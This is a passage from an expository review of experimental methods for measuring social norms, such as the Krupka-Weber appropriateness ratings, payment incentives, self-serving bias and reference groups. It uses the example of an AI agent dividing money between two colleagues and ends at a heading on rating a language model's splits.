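Raters might also adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking. Fallucchi and colleagues tested this by asking 1,497 men to match other men's ratings of behaviour described in stories, such as sexism about careers or aggression among male fans. In a separate check, 198 men had confirmed that they expected women to disapprove of such behaviour more than men do.

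About half the participants saw a photograph of a male researcher, and the rest saw one of a female researcher. Nobody received a bonus for matching. If the men wanted to please the researcher, those who saw the woman should have given harsher ratings. The two groups answered almost identically (d = −0.033). In the second round of data collection, the photograph stayed on screen while the men rated the stories, and this made no difference either.

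Fallucchi and colleagues found no bias, so they didn't test whether payment would remove it. A photograph in an online survey is also mild pressure. An employee whose boss asks what counts as a fair division of a bonus may be more careful about the answer.

### Raters with money at stake

The raters in these experiments were judging other people's behaviour, but Ana and Ben would be judging a division of their own money, so each might be tempted to report a norm that suits them. Fallucchi and colleagues call this *moral hypocrisy* and designed another study to provoke it.

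The 2,512 participants first transcribed ten strings of letters and numbers. The strings included characters that are hard to tell apart, such as "I" and "l", so success was partly luck. Each participant then learned that they had done either better or worse than an earlier participant. Fallucchi and colleagues could randomize this news without lying, because almost everyone had done better than some earlier participants and worse than others.

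The participants then rated how socially appropriate it would be to give a 50p bonus to whichever of the two had done better. Some participants could earn a further £1 if their rating matched the most common one. Everyone received the 50p regardless.

Fallucchi and colleagues collected the data in three waves:

| Wave | Pay for matching | Mean rating by those who would gain | Mean rating by those who would lose | Cohen's d |
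|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 (484 people) | None | 0.680 | 0.671 | −0.019 |
| 9 January 2025 (1,020 people) | None | 0.717 | 0.605 | −0.228 |
| Both unpaid waves together | None | 0.705 | 0.626 | −0.165 |
| 10 January 2025 (1,008 people) | £1 | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.015 |

Unpaid raters who stood to lose the 50p considered the rule less appropriate than those who stood to gain it. This gap disappeared among paid raters, because those who stood to lose rated the rule higher than their unpaid counterparts did, and those who stood to gain rated it lower.

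The bias was small even between the unpaid groups, whose mean ratings differed by 0.079. Neighbouring answers on the scale are about 0.67 apart, so this difference is equivalent to 12 people in every 100 moving by one step. Both groups still found the rule appropriate on average. A shift of this size matters more for an action rated near the middle of the scale. In the taking version of the original dictator game, for example, the 6/4 split had a mean rating of −0.09, and an upward shift of 0.079 would bring it almost to zero.

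### What the three waves can show

Fallucchi and colleagues first planned a single experiment with paid and unpaid raters. After 484 unpaid people had taken part, they ran a preregistered interim check. The gap between the two groups was so small that they would have needed a much larger sample to show that payment reduced it, so they stopped. They then preregistered a new unpaid experiment, about twice as large, to see whether they could rule out even a small bias. They found one and ran the paid version the next day.

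As a result, chance decided who would gain or lose from the rule, but not who was paid for matching. Chance didn't decide gains or losses for people who transcribed none or all of the strings correctly, but leaving them out doesn't change the results. The gap within each wave is therefore good evidence about self-serving ratings at that time, but the conclusion about payment depends on comparing people who took part on different days.

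Participants recruited on consecutive days are probably much alike, but the two unpaid waves, less than three weeks apart, gave quite different results. The gap was 0.009 in the first and 0.112 in the second, a difference of 0.103, which is larger than the estimated payment effect of 0.086. A rough calculation from the published averages gives the difference between the unpaid waves a p-value of about 0.04, so it may be partly chance. If chance or a change in participants can move the gap this much without payment, either could also explain some of the fall in the paid wave.

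Some of the improvement on 10 January may also have been regression to the mean. Fallucchi and colleagues ran the paid wave because the wave before it had shown a bias, and when researchers follow up a result because it stood out, they often get a weaker one the next time, even if they change nothing.

Fallucchi and colleagues hadn't planned to combine the two unpaid waves, but doing so makes their conclusion harder to reach, because the first wave lowers the estimated bias. They get the same result without the first wave. The estimate of 0.086 has a standard error of 0.039, so the plausible range is about 0.01 to 0.16. Payment probably reduces self-serving ratings, but these data can't establish that it removes them completely, which is what Fallucchi and colleagues suggest. A new experiment that randomly assigned payment within a single wave would be much more convincing.

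They also cite similar evidence from Amasino, Pace and van der Weele, who studied views about redistributing money. People gave self-serving answers when asked for their own opinions without payment, but not in the paid Krupka-Weber task. The two questions differed in content as well as payment, so this evidence supports the same conclusion only indirectly.

Fallucchi and colleagues recommend paying raters who judge actions they could have taken themselves earlier in the experiment. This advice seems to apply to Ana and Ben too, but a bonus may not work as well for them. Raters in the experiment could earn £1 for matching and had only 50p at stake in the rule, whereas Ana and Ben might be dividing hundreds of pounds. They would also have more reason to bias their ratings if these could influence what the agent does.

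The other reason is that the bonus rewards agreement with whoever else is answering. If the company behind Ana's agent asked only people in Ana's position, and they all expected one another to favour the person who divides the money, the self-serving rating would earn the bonus.

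## Whether simpler questions give the same ratings

The original Krupka-Weber instructions ask raters whether they "believe" an action is socially appropriate, but raters earn a bonus for giving the most common answer. A rater who disapproves of a 6/4 split but expects most people to tolerate it could either give her own view or predict everyone else's to earn the bonus. If many raters give their own views, the task partly measures personal norms. Researchers could drop the bonus and ask people what they think if both approaches produce the same ratings.

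### Six versions of the instructions

In *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, König-Kersting (2024) tested whether this conflict affects the ratings. He recruited 1,228 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and asked them to rate the eleven options in the giving version of the $10 dictator game. Everyone received $0.75, and in four of the six versions of the rating task, raters could earn another $0.75 by matching the most common rating. He ran the experiment twice with different people, with about 100 raters per version each time.

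Afterwards, raters had to recall whether their task had been to give their own view or most people's view, and what their payment depended on. In experiment 2, they also had to answer both questions correctly before they could start rating. The table shows how many remembered correctly at the end of each experiment, with experiment 1 first.

| Whose view the question asks for | Bonus for matching | Recalled the task | Recalled the payment |
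|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Yes, with one reminder (the original design) | 47%, 62% | 53%, 70% |
| Own | Yes, with a reminder at every rating | 52%, 62% | 44%, 62% |
| Own | Yes, with no reminder after the instructions | 51%, 68% | 44%, 69% |
| Most people's | Yes | 63%, 79% | 38%, 71% |
| Own | No | 50%, 68% | 44%, 74% |
| Most people's | No | 51%, 76% | 41%, 69% |

The ratings were nearly the same in all six versions. The frequency of reminders about the bonus made no systematic difference. Unpaid raters gave practically the same ratings as paid ones, whether the unpaid raters were reporting their own views or guessing other people's.

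The one exception was that paid raters who read a question about most people's views, which removes the conflict, rated gifts from $0 to $3 significantly differently from paid raters in the original design. The difference appeared in the first experiment and in the pooled data, but not in the second experiment or among raters who remembered how they earned the bonus. König-Kersting concludes that the conflict "is of no consequence", which is a little too strong because the exception concerns exactly the splits that a selfish dictator would choose. He could also have missed differences smaller than about 0.2, since the pooled data had about 200 raters per version.

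### How many raters understood the task

In the first experiment, 52% of raters remembered their task and 44% remembered what their payment depended on. Guessing would produce about 50% on the task question, which had two possible answers, and 33% on the payment question, which had three. Many raters had probably not read the instructions carefully.

The conflicting wording can't be the main reason raters misremembered the task, because those who only gave their own opinion, with no bonus, remembered it no better than the others. In the original design, a "wrong" answer about the task may not show a misunderstanding, since the instructions ask for one thing and the bonus rewards another.

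Making raters answer the questions in advance raised both figures to 69%, but the ratings hardly changed. König-Kersting suggests that understanding the task may make little difference in this game because people's own views are close to the social norm. A rater who mistakenly gives her own view would therefore answer much like one who correctly predicts the other raters' answers. He warns against concluding that comprehension doesn't matter in general.

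### An unusually narrow range

The mean ratings in König-Kersting's experiments ranged only from −0.10 to 0.56. In the giving version of the 2013 experiment, they ranged from −0.80 for keeping everything to 0.87 for an equal split. König-Kersting's raters also rated the equal split highest, but they rated even their lowest-rated option as almost neutral.

Inattention could produce such a range. Suppose that 40% of raters answered like those in 2013, while the other 60% clicked "somewhat appropriate" (0.33) without thinking. The mean ratings would be:

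- keeping everything: 0.4 × (−0.80) + 0.6 × 0.33 ≈ −0.12
- splitting equally: 0.4 × 0.87 + 0.6 × 0.33 ≈ 0.55

These are almost exactly the ends of the observed range. The calculation shows only that inattention is a possible explanation. If it were the main one, the advance questions should have widened the range, and they didn't. However, someone can pass two multiple-choice questions and still click carelessly through eleven ratings.

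If many raters were careless, the agreement between the six versions is also weaker evidence that simpler questions give the same ratings. Careless raters answer the same way whatever the instructions ask, so including them makes the differences between versions look smaller. If only 40% of raters paid attention, a real difference of 0.25 among those raters would appear as 0.10.

König-Kersting doubts that the online sample was responsible, because other researchers, including Fallucchi and Nosenzo, found much wider ranges on the same website. He suspects the presentation, because his raters saw the options one at a time in random order, whereas the 2013 raters filled in a sorted table. Giving $2 may look kinder to someone who can't see "give $5" a few rows away. This is plausible, but he didn't show any raters a table to test it.

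People can also judge selfish splits mildly when they do see a table. In *Applying Adam Smith's Theory of Moral Sentiments to elicited social norms* (2022), Serdarevic and Tjøtta showed 499 people from a representative Norwegian panel a table of five ways to divide 2,000 kroner, then worth about $217. The raters gave keeping everything a mean rating of only −0.24, and 36% of them called it appropriate. The country and the amount both differed from those in the 2013 experiment, so either might explain the milder judgment.

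If an agent used a fixed cutoff, the splits it could propose would depend on which ratings it used. For example, the rule "never propose a split rated below −0.5" would exclude 10/0 and 9/1 under the 2013 ratings but allow every split under König-Kersting's.

### Asking for opinions first and guesses second

Another approach avoids the conflict by asking two separate questions. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, first asked participants whether they thought dictators should split the money about equally. Participants then guessed how many others had said yes, and were paid for correct guesses.

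In this two-stage method, Ruth only has to predict people's opinions, not their predictions. Researchers can also detect pluralistic ignorance, because they learn both what people think and what people believe others think.

The main drawback is that researchers can't check or reward honesty in the first stage. *Measuring norms*, by Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough, tested whether people give answers that make them look good because of this. Charness and colleagues report that the effect was small and not statistically significant. They see a greater threat when people have a reason to hide their views and everyone else knows this.

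A yes/no question about a single action also doesn't produce an appropriateness profile, so some researchers use the four-point scale in both stages. Plaß did this in December 2024 with 438 people in the UK for *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure*. They also decided how to divide £2.50 with another participant, and she counted giving £1 or £1.25 as a fair share.

Most participants (59%) personally considered a fair share "very appropriate", but only 39% guessed that this was the most common answer, while 52% guessed "somewhat appropriate". Participants underestimated how strongly others approved of sharing, even in a game where nearly everyone approves at least mildly.

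Paying 25p for a correct guess seemed to make correct guesses more common. With the bonus, 41% guessed correctly, compared with 28% without it. Plaß had predicted this and used a one-sided test, which gives p = 0.027. A two-sided test gives about 0.053, so the evidence is moderate.

She also asked 108 of the participants about giving only 25p or 50p. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 4 (very appropriate), their own ratings averaged 1.73 and their guesses of the most common rating averaged 2.17. Participants seem to have overestimated how tolerant others were of low shares, but this explains less than half of the gap. The rest comes from comparing average opinions with guesses about the most common one. The most common opinion was "somewhat inappropriate", which scores 2, so perfect guesses would have averaged 2.00. The same problem arises when researchers compare plain opinions with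 ratings from the Krupka-Weber task.

### Giving and taking under five methods

The studies so far compare the ratings that different methods produce for a single game. A harder test is whether the methods show the same change in ratings from one game to another. To test this, Huffman and colleagues assigned 751 Americans to one of five methods and to either the giving or the taking version of the original game.

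One group, the "evaluators", rated each action without a bonus. Two groups guessed the evaluators' most common ratings, one with a $2 bonus and one without. The last two groups did the Krupka-Weber task, again one with the bonus and one without. The table shows the average rating of the five splits that leave the dictator with more than half, from 10/0 to 6/4.

| Method | Giving | Taking | Difference |
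|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, unpaid | −0.25 | −0.68 | 0.43 |
| Guessing evaluators' ratings, paid | −0.28 | −0.64 | 0.36 |
| Guessing evaluators' ratings, unpaid | −0.41 | −0.68 | 0.27 |
| Krupka-Weber task, paid | −0.42 | −0.64 | 0.22 |
| Krupka-Weber task, unpaid | −0.40 | −0.57 | 0.17 |
| Krupka-Weber task, original 2013 raters | −0.38 | −0.57 | 0.19 |

People judged taking more harshly than giving with every method. The paid Krupka-Weber ratings were close to the original 2013 ratings, even though the new raters were a cross-section of American adults and most of the original raters came from university participant pools.

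The difference was about twice as large among evaluators as in the paid Krupka-Weber task, where it was 0.22, and this contrast is statistically significant. The paid guessers' difference of 0.36 is not reliably larger than 0.22.

The evaluators and the paid Krupka-Weber raters disagreed mostly about giving. They were about equally harsh on taking, but the evaluators were more lenient towards someone who gives less than half. If Ana's agent starts with all the money and keeps more than half for her, the Krupka-Weber ratings would be harsher than the ratings people give when asked directly.

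Huffman and colleagues suggest that raters who are unsure what others will answer rely on the final amounts of money, which are the same in both versions. This would shrink the difference in ratings between them. Huffman and colleagues think this uncertainty matters more than confusion about the instructions. The averages give this view some support, because random answers from confused raters would pull a mean rating towards zero, but the Krupka-Weber ratings for giving are further from zero than the evaluators' ratings.

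However, many participants were confused about how they should answer. When asked about this before rating anything, almost half of those in the two Krupka-Weber groups got it wrong on their first attempt, compared with fewer than 10% of evaluators. The evaluators' question was easier, because they chose between the correct answer and an obviously absurd one, while the other groups could also choose "personal beliefs", a tempting mistake. But the groups guessing evaluators' ratings also had that option and still did much better than the Krupka-Weber groups, so the Krupka-Weber task does seem harder to understand.

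Again, the conflicting wording does not fully explain the errors. People who read the unpaid Krupka-Weber instructions were simply told to guess the most common rating, but they averaged 0.55 errors, compared with 0.39 for people who read the original wording with a bonus.

### Who owns the money at the start

The Norwegian experiment also compared giving with taking, using the Krupka-Weber task in both cases. In its taking version, the recipient started with all 2,000 kroner, whereas in the 2013 version each player started with half. This changed the ratings much more:

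| Final split in kroner (dictator/recipient) | Dictator owns the money and can give | Recipient owns the money and dictator can take |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000/0 | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| 1,500/500 | 0.22 | −0.68 |
| 1,000/1,000 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 500/1,500 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 0/2,000 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

When the recipient owned everything, raters no longer thought an equal split was best. They preferred the dictator to take nothing, and 45% called taking half inappropriate. Other Norwegians who played the game for real money left the recipient an average of 33% in the giving version and 71% in the taking version.

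Serdarevic and Tjøtta then placed the money in a common pool, from which the dictator either gave to the recipient or took for herself. The difference between giving and taking disappeared, though only 78 students rated this version, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The result still suggests that who owns the money matters more than whether the action is called giving or taking. If Ana and Ben have earned a joint bonus that neither has received yet, describing a 6/4 split as "giving Ben 4" or "taking 6 for Ana" may not change how people judge it.

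### Which ratings predict behaviour best

Huffman and colleagues refitted the original formula to the 106 dictators' choices, using each set of ratings in turn. They compared the results using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where a lower score means a better fit after penalizing extra parameters.

| Ratings used in the formula | AIC |
|---|---|
| Evaluators | 417.8 |
| Krupka-Weber task, paid | 419.6 |
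| Krupka-Weber task, original 2013 ratings | 420.9 |
| Guessing evaluators' ratings, unpaid | 421.3 |
| Guessing evaluators' ratings, paid | 421.5 |
| Krupka-Weber task, unpaid | 422.5 |

The evaluators' plain, unpaid ratings fit the dictators' choices slightly better than the other ratings do. A model in which dictators choose at random would score about 508, so all six sets of ratings improve the predictions by a similar amount. The evaluators' ratings lead the paid Krupka-Weber task by 1.9, which means the observed choices are about two and a half times as likely under the evaluators' ratings as under the paid ones. This is weak evidence, and it comes from a single group of students.

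By contrast, Bogliacino, Aycinena and Kimbrough (2023), in *Measuring Norms*, found that Krupka-Weber ratings predicted behaviour better than Bicchieri and Xiao's two-stage method or a new method of their own, which asks people to predict the whole distribution of opinions. They compared the methods across three dictator games that differed in who held the money at the start. The Krupka-Weber task was also less likely to indicate a norm where none existed.

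The two results are compatible. Bogliacino and colleagues did not include plain four-point ratings of every action, the method that performed best in the other study. Among the methods that both studies cover in some form, the paid Krupka-Weber task performed slightly better than guesses about other people's opinions in each study.

The form of the answers may also explain why the Krupka-Weber task did well. Charness and colleagues note that in the new method people divide a fixed number of tokens among the actions, so the scores are relative. If nearly all the tokens go to the equal split, 6/4 and 10/0 both score near zero, and the scores can't explain why dictators might accept one and avoid the other. The Krupka-Weber task and the evaluators' question both produce a separate rating for each action, which the formula requires.

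The games also differed. According to Huffman and colleagues, the three games didn't include the 2013 taking version. The evaluators' ratings differed most from the others in the contrast between that version and the giving version, so those ratings may have no advantage elsewhere.

Even the best ratings of what people ought to do may predict choices poorly when other people ignore the norm. In the working-paper version of their study, Bicchieri and Xiao (2007) report that when dictators' beliefs about others' behaviour conflicted with their beliefs about others' opinions, only their beliefs about behaviour significantly predicted their choices.

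### Questions on which people disagree

In the dictator game, most people privately favour an equal split and know that others do too. The methods would therefore agree in this game even if they measured different things.

Suppose Ana did most of the work on a joint project, and 55% of people consider it very appropriate for her to keep 7 of the 10 units, while 45% consider it very inappropriate. If researchers ask people for their own opinions, the mean rating is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. If the same people do the Krupka-Weber task and know how opinion is divided, they should all answer "very appropriate" to earn the bonus, and the mean is 1. If they wrongly believe that most people object, they should all answer "very inappropriate", and the mean is −1.

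If 95% were in favour, plain opinions would average 0.90 and well-informed Krupka-Weber raters would still average 1. An experiment could easily miss that difference. Real raters coordinate less neatly, as their scattered answers about very generous gifts showed in 2013. But the bonus rewards them for ignoring the minority, which makes a divided group look more united than it is.

König-Kersting cites two earlier studies in which personal beliefs did not match social norms well, one of them set in the corporate hierarchy of financial services. Huffman and colleagues also advise against relying on plain opinions where norms are controversial, partly because people may hide unpopular views when they aren't rewarded for honesty. Their own evaluators read the original definition of "socially appropriate", which refers to what most people think, so their answers were not purely private opinions.

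A little evidence comes from outside the dictator game. Charness and colleagues report that Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, who studied how laws affect norms, found consistent results with the Krupka-Weber task and a four-point version of the two-stage method. But both methods ask people to predict others' answers, so we can't tell from this agreement whether researchers could replace them with a plain question about people's own opinions.

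## Whether people with a stake, and different groups, report different norms

Most of the raters so far had no stake in the split they rated, but Ana and Ben do. If Ana has just kept 8 of 10 units, she has a reason to call an 8/2 split acceptable, and Ben has a reason to call it unacceptable. But if the Krupka-Weber task measures a norm that existed before the split, both should give the same rating as a stranger.

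### Dictators, recipients and spectators

Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton tested whether people with a stake report different norms, using 114 students at Maastricht University. Thirty-eight were spectators, who read about a €10 dictator game and rated its eleven possible splits. The other 76 played the game first. A random draw made half of them dictators and half recipients, and the two groups sat in separate rooms. The players received instructions for the rating task only after each recipient had learned their dictator's decision, so no dictator could choose a split with the ratings in mind.

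Participants earned a €10 bonus if they gave the same rating as one randomly chosen participant in the same role. Dictators knew they had to match other dictators, so if they shared a more lenient standard, they could all have reported it and earned the bonus. This made the test stricter than if dictators had also needed to match recipients, because the bonus would then have pushed both groups towards the same answers and agreement between them would have meant little.

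These are the mean ratings:

| Split (dictator/recipient) | Spectators | Dictators | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/0 | −0.81 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| 9/1 | −0.58 | −0.68 | −0.53 |
| 8/2 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| 7/3 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| 6/4 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 5/5 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 4/6 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 3/7 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 2/8 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 1/9 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
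| 0/10 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

The most common answer for each split was the same in all three groups. Dictators rated the first five splits very slightly more harshly than recipients did, with an average of −0.34 compared with −0.31. Self-serving dictators would have rated these splits more leniently than recipients did.

Erkut and colleagues compared the groups with randomization tests, which shuffle the group labels many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. No two of the three groups differed significantly, even at the 10% level.

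The spectators' ratings also closely matched those from the 2013 experiment. Only the rating of the 6/4 split differed at the 10% level (0.28 against 0.14). With eleven independent tests, there would be a 69% chance of at least one such result even if nothing had changed.

### How much the null result shows

With groups of only 38, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a Cohen's d of about 0.65 at the usual 5% significance level. For the 7/3 split, that is a gap of about 0.27 between the mean ratings of dictators and recipients. The self-serving gap among unpaid raters of the 50p pay rule was much smaller, with a d of about 0.2. Even at the 10% level, Erkut and colleagues would have had less than a one in four chance of detecting a gap of that size in any one row. Their result is good evidence against a large bias but can't rule out a small one.

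The dictator game also leaves little room for bias, because the equal split is an obvious answer. About 80% of each group called it very appropriate. A dictator who kept €9 could hardly expect other dictators to rate that highly, even if she wanted to believe they would. The 7/3 split is more informative because people disagreed about it. It was rated on the appropriate side of the scale by 42% of spectators, 42% of dictators and 37% of recipients, so there was no clear sign of bias even where the norm was less obvious. But nobody in this game had worked for the money, and a dispute over who deserves more would give each side a reasonable argument for its own share.

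The comparison is also limited because it pools all the dictators. If only those who kept nearly everything adjusted their ratings, the generous ones would dilute the effect. The dictators had also divided the money before giving their ratings, so a lenient rating could ease their consciences but not increase their share.

Evidence suggests that people do ease their consciences in this way when they report personal norms. Erkut and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Rustichini and Villeval, who asked people what they considered fair before and after they played dictator, ultimatum and trust games. People who broke their initial standard tended to change it afterwards. Erkut and colleagues suggest that people's own opinions are easier to bend than their beliefs about what others consider appropriate. That is plausible, but the two studies differed in design as well as in the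 question they asked. Rustichini and Villeval could compare each person's judgments before and after playing, which makes a change easier to notice.

Castillo, Choo and Grimm (2022), in *Do different people report the same social norms?*, ran a similar test using a more complex game with richer interactions, in which some players had conflicting incentives. They found that different people still reported the same norms. König-Kersting adds that this held across roles, experiences in the game, and social preferences (how much people care about what others get). This makes it less likely that the Maastricht result depends on the simplicity of the dictator game.

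Experience may still affect the norms people report in some cases. Charness and colleagues cite a study by Schmidt and others in which laboratory participants who had already played the dictator game reported different norms for it than those who had not. Experience made no such difference when participants rated everyday situations.

### Advisers and their leaders

Dictators and recipients in these experiments came from the same student population and were assigned their roles at random. Groups that differ in their work, training or loyalties may report different norms. Burks and Krupka (2011), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Identifying Norms and Normative Expectations*, looked for such differences among 45 financial advisers and 9 corporate leaders at a large American financial services firm.

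All participants read three stories about an adviser with an ethical dilemma and rated the adviser's options on the usual four-point scale, with "ethically" in place of "socially". They rated each option three times. First they tried to match the rating of a randomly chosen adviser, then that of a randomly chosen leader, and finally they gave their own opinion without a bonus. A quarter of the participants, chosen at random, received $10 for every match.

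The group that a rater has to match is called the *reference group*. Changing it changes what the ratings measure:

| Who rates | Trying to match an adviser | Trying to match a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers | The advisers' own norm | What advisers think leaders expect of them |
| Leaders | What leaders think the advisers' norm is | What leaders expect of advisers |

In one story, an adviser called David tells his colleague Tanya that two clients forgot to initial a page of their paperwork. They were about to go on holiday and he was afraid of losing their business, so he initialled it for them. Company policy requires Tanya to report him. These are the mean ratings of her options when each group tried to match its own members:

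| What Tanya does | Advisers | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing and doesn't report him | −0.85 | −1.00 |
| Tells him it was wrong but doesn't report him | −0.44 | −1.00 |
| Tells him it was wrong and not to tell her such things again, but doesn't report him | −0.47 | −0.93 |
| Warns that she will report him if he does it again | −0.35 | −0.56 |
| Says nothing to him but reports him | 0.41 | 0.72 |
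| Tells him it was wrong and reports him | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Both groups thought that Tanya should report David, but they disagreed about how bad it would be if she only told him off. All nine leaders called that very inappropriate, while only a third of the advisers did, and 18% of the advisers called it somewhat appropriate. The groups differ significantly only in the second and third rows. There are only nine leaders, so one of them answering one step higher or lower would change their mean by 0.07, but the gaps in those two rows are about 0.5.

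When the advisers tried to match leaders instead, their ratings came close to the leaders' own ratings. So the same people, rating the same actions on the same scale, reported different norms depending on whom they were told to match. The leaders also predicted the advisers' ratings fairly well. Burks and Krupka conclude that the two groups understood each other but disagreed. They suggest that loyalty to colleagues made the advisers reluctant to condemn Tanya fully.

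The other two stories were about how advisers treat clients, and they produced less conflict. In one, a retired teacher wants to put his whole pension payout into a single property fund. Advisers and leaders differed on two of the six options, including making the trade after he signs a statement acknowledging the risks. Here the leaders knew what the advisers thought, but the advisers believed that the leaders agreed with them, so Burks and Krupka interpret the difference as a misunderstanding.

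In the remaining story, an adviser can recommend products that pay him a larger commission but suit the client less well. Of the three stories, this is the most similar to the situation of an AI agent whose maker profits from its choices. The two groups' norms agreed, although the leaders expected the advisers to tolerate the worst options somewhat more than the advisers actually did.

### Whom Ana's agent should ask about

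Anyone who collects ratings for an agent has to decide who the raters are and whose answers they must match. In the story about David, a researcher could have learned the leaders' norm by asking advisers. In the story about the pension, asking advisers would have given the wrong answer for two options, and the researcher could have discovered this only by asking the leaders too. Similarly, if Ana and Ben are dividing a bonus at work, employees might be right or wrong about what managers consider acceptable.

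Recruiting members of a group isn't enough to measure its norm. Charness and colleagues cite two studies in which people with different social identities, such as Republicans and Democrats, reported separate group norms only when the experimenters drew attention to those identities. Ana's colleagues might therefore report what people in general think, unless the instructions tell them to match the answers of others at their firm.

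The choice of whom to match also matters for habits that vary by country. *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) asked participants born in the United States and elsewhere about tipping and punctuality, and varied whose answers they had to match. An agent splitting a restaurant bill might need to know whether the diners expect one another to follow local customs or the ones they grew up with.

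Burks and Krupka also have some evidence about which group matters most to the advisers. Advisers whose personal opinions were further from their peers' norm were less satisfied with their jobs and, in a separate game, more likely to lie to another participant to gain $100. Distance from the leaders' norm was similarly associated with both, though less strongly with lying. The evidence on lying comes from only 28 people, 7 of whom lied, and none of these results show that the disagreement caused the behaviour.

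### The same mean with and without agreement

Even when the reference group is clear, its mean rating can hide disagreement. Suppose two offices have 60 employees each, and every employee gives their own opinion of a 7/3 split in favour of the person who did more work.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate | 0 | 20 |
| Somewhat inappropriate | 0 | 0 |
| Somewhat appropriate | 60 | 0 |
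| Very appropriate | 0 | 40 |
| Mean rating | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.94 |
| Chance that two random colleagues agree | 100% | 55% |

In the second office, the mean is (40 × 1 + 20 × (−1))/60 = 0.33, the score for "somewhat appropriate", although nobody gave that answer. If Ana's agent proposes 7/3, Ben will mildly approve in the first office, but in the second there is about a one in three chance that he will strongly disapprove.

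The modal rating is even more misleading here. Niszczota and Antoniou define a social norm as the most common response, and by that definition the second office approves of 7/3 more strongly than the first.

Reporting the standard deviation as well would distinguish the two offices, but Charness and colleagues point out a problem with using it to compare actions. Ratings can't go above 1 or below −1, so they have less room to vary when the mean is near either end. The standard deviation can be as high as 0.94 when the mean is 0.33, but no higher than 0.44 when the mean is 0.9. An action with a higher mean may therefore look less controversial partly because the scale limits how much its ratings can vary.

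People in the offices gave their own opinions. In the paid Krupka-Weber task, the bonus would encourage people in the second office to ignore the minority view, so even the standard deviation might not reveal the division. If the ratings did vary, the standard deviation alone couldn't show whether people were unsure what the norm was, or knew of two competing norms and couldn't tell which one the others would report.

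### Methods that record disagreement

Researchers have developed several ways to get more information from each rater. Charness and colleagues describe one by Schmidt (2025), which keeps the Krupka-Weber scale but gives each rater 100 tokens to distribute among the four answers. Raters earn €0.20 for every token they put on the answer that receives the most tokens on average. They can put all 100 on one answer if they are certain, or spread them out if they aren't.

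One weakness is that spreading the tokens lowers a rater's average earnings. Ruth, for example, thought there was a 75% chance that "somewhat appropriate" would be the most common rating of a 6/4 split, and gave the other answers 20%, 3% and 2%. If she believes the same about which answer will win here, she earns €15 on average by putting all her tokens on "somewhat appropriate", but about €12 by distributing them in line with her beliefs. A rater who cares only about average earnings would therefore look certain even when she isn't. The method reveals uncertainty only among people who will give up some money for a safer result, or who don't calculate that closely. Schmidt still found that people complied less with norms they were uncertain about.

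Dimant's 2023 method uses a payment rule that rewards people for admitting uncertainty. One group plays a game and also states what a player should do. A second group distributes 10 points among the possible actions to show what they think the first group said (the injunctive norm), and can do the same for what the first group did (the descriptive norm).

Charness and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players contribute between 0 and 4 tokens to a common pot. The payment in dollars is

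0.5 + p − 0.5 × (the sum of the squared shares of all five options),

where p is the share of the points on the option that turns out to be correct. Suppose Clara thinks "contribute 0" and "contribute 4" are equally likely to be correct. If she puts all her points on one of them, she gets $1 or nothing, an average of $0.50. If she puts half on each, she gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.25) = $0.75 either way. So she does better to report that opinion is divided. Her answer averages 2 tokens, the same as if she had put every point on "contribute 2", but the two answers describe very different groups.

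Such differences may also affect behaviour. Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues (2023) studied a representative sample of Americans and argue in *Strategic Behavior with Tight, Loose and Polarized Norms* that people's reactions to others' behaviour depend on its whole distribution as well as its average.

The method has two main limitations. The payment rule rewards honesty only for risk-neutral people. The points also show which action people are thought to recommend, but not whether they would tolerate the alternatives. Even if Ben's colleagues all recommended 5/5, Ana's agent would not know whether they would object to 6/4.

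Panizza and colleagues (2024) address this second limitation by asking for complete appropriateness profiles. As Charness and colleagues describe it, participants in their *norm-drawing task* draw a separate profile for each norm they think exists in a group, up to ten, and then estimate how many out of 100 group members would endorse each profile. If Ana did most of the work on a project, for example, a participant might draw one profile that peaks at 5/5 and another that peaks at 7/3.

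A participant's chance of winning a prize depends on how much their estimates overlap with the average estimates of the others. Suppose someone estimates that 70 people endorse the equal profile and 30 endorse the other, while the average estimate is 50 for each. The overlap is the sum of the smaller numbers for each profile, 50 + 30 = 80, which gives an 80% chance of the prize. As in the Krupka-Weber task, participants earn more by agreeing with each other, so their estimates can be wrong about what people actually endorse.

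Panizza and colleagues found that participants reported four to five different views on average, even for the dictator game. About 80% of raters call the equal split in that game very appropriate, but people who agree about the best split can disagree about the others. In the Maastricht experiment, 55% of spectators called giving everything away very appropriate and 32% called it very inappropriate. Dictators and recipients were divided in much the same way. The mean ratings were similar across roles, but they don't show this disagreement within each role.

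Asking people to draw several norms may encourage them to invent some. Charness and colleagues raise this concern about a paper version of the task, in which participants would receive several blank sheets. But Kimbrough and colleagues (2024) found evidence of multiple norms without asking participants to identify more than one. They collected Krupka-Weber ratings from the same people more than once and used a statistical model to sort them into groups with similar profiles. The pattern of variation between people, and within people over time, fitted several norms better than random error around a single norm.

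The drawing task also has a coarser scale. Panizza and colleagues reduced it to three answers ("appropriate", "inappropriate" and "neither") because their pilot studies suggested that participants would find it harder to coordinate with more. The task therefore doesn't distinguish "somewhat" from "very" inappropriate, which was the main point on which the advisers and their leaders disagreed.

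## How people rate a language model that divides £10

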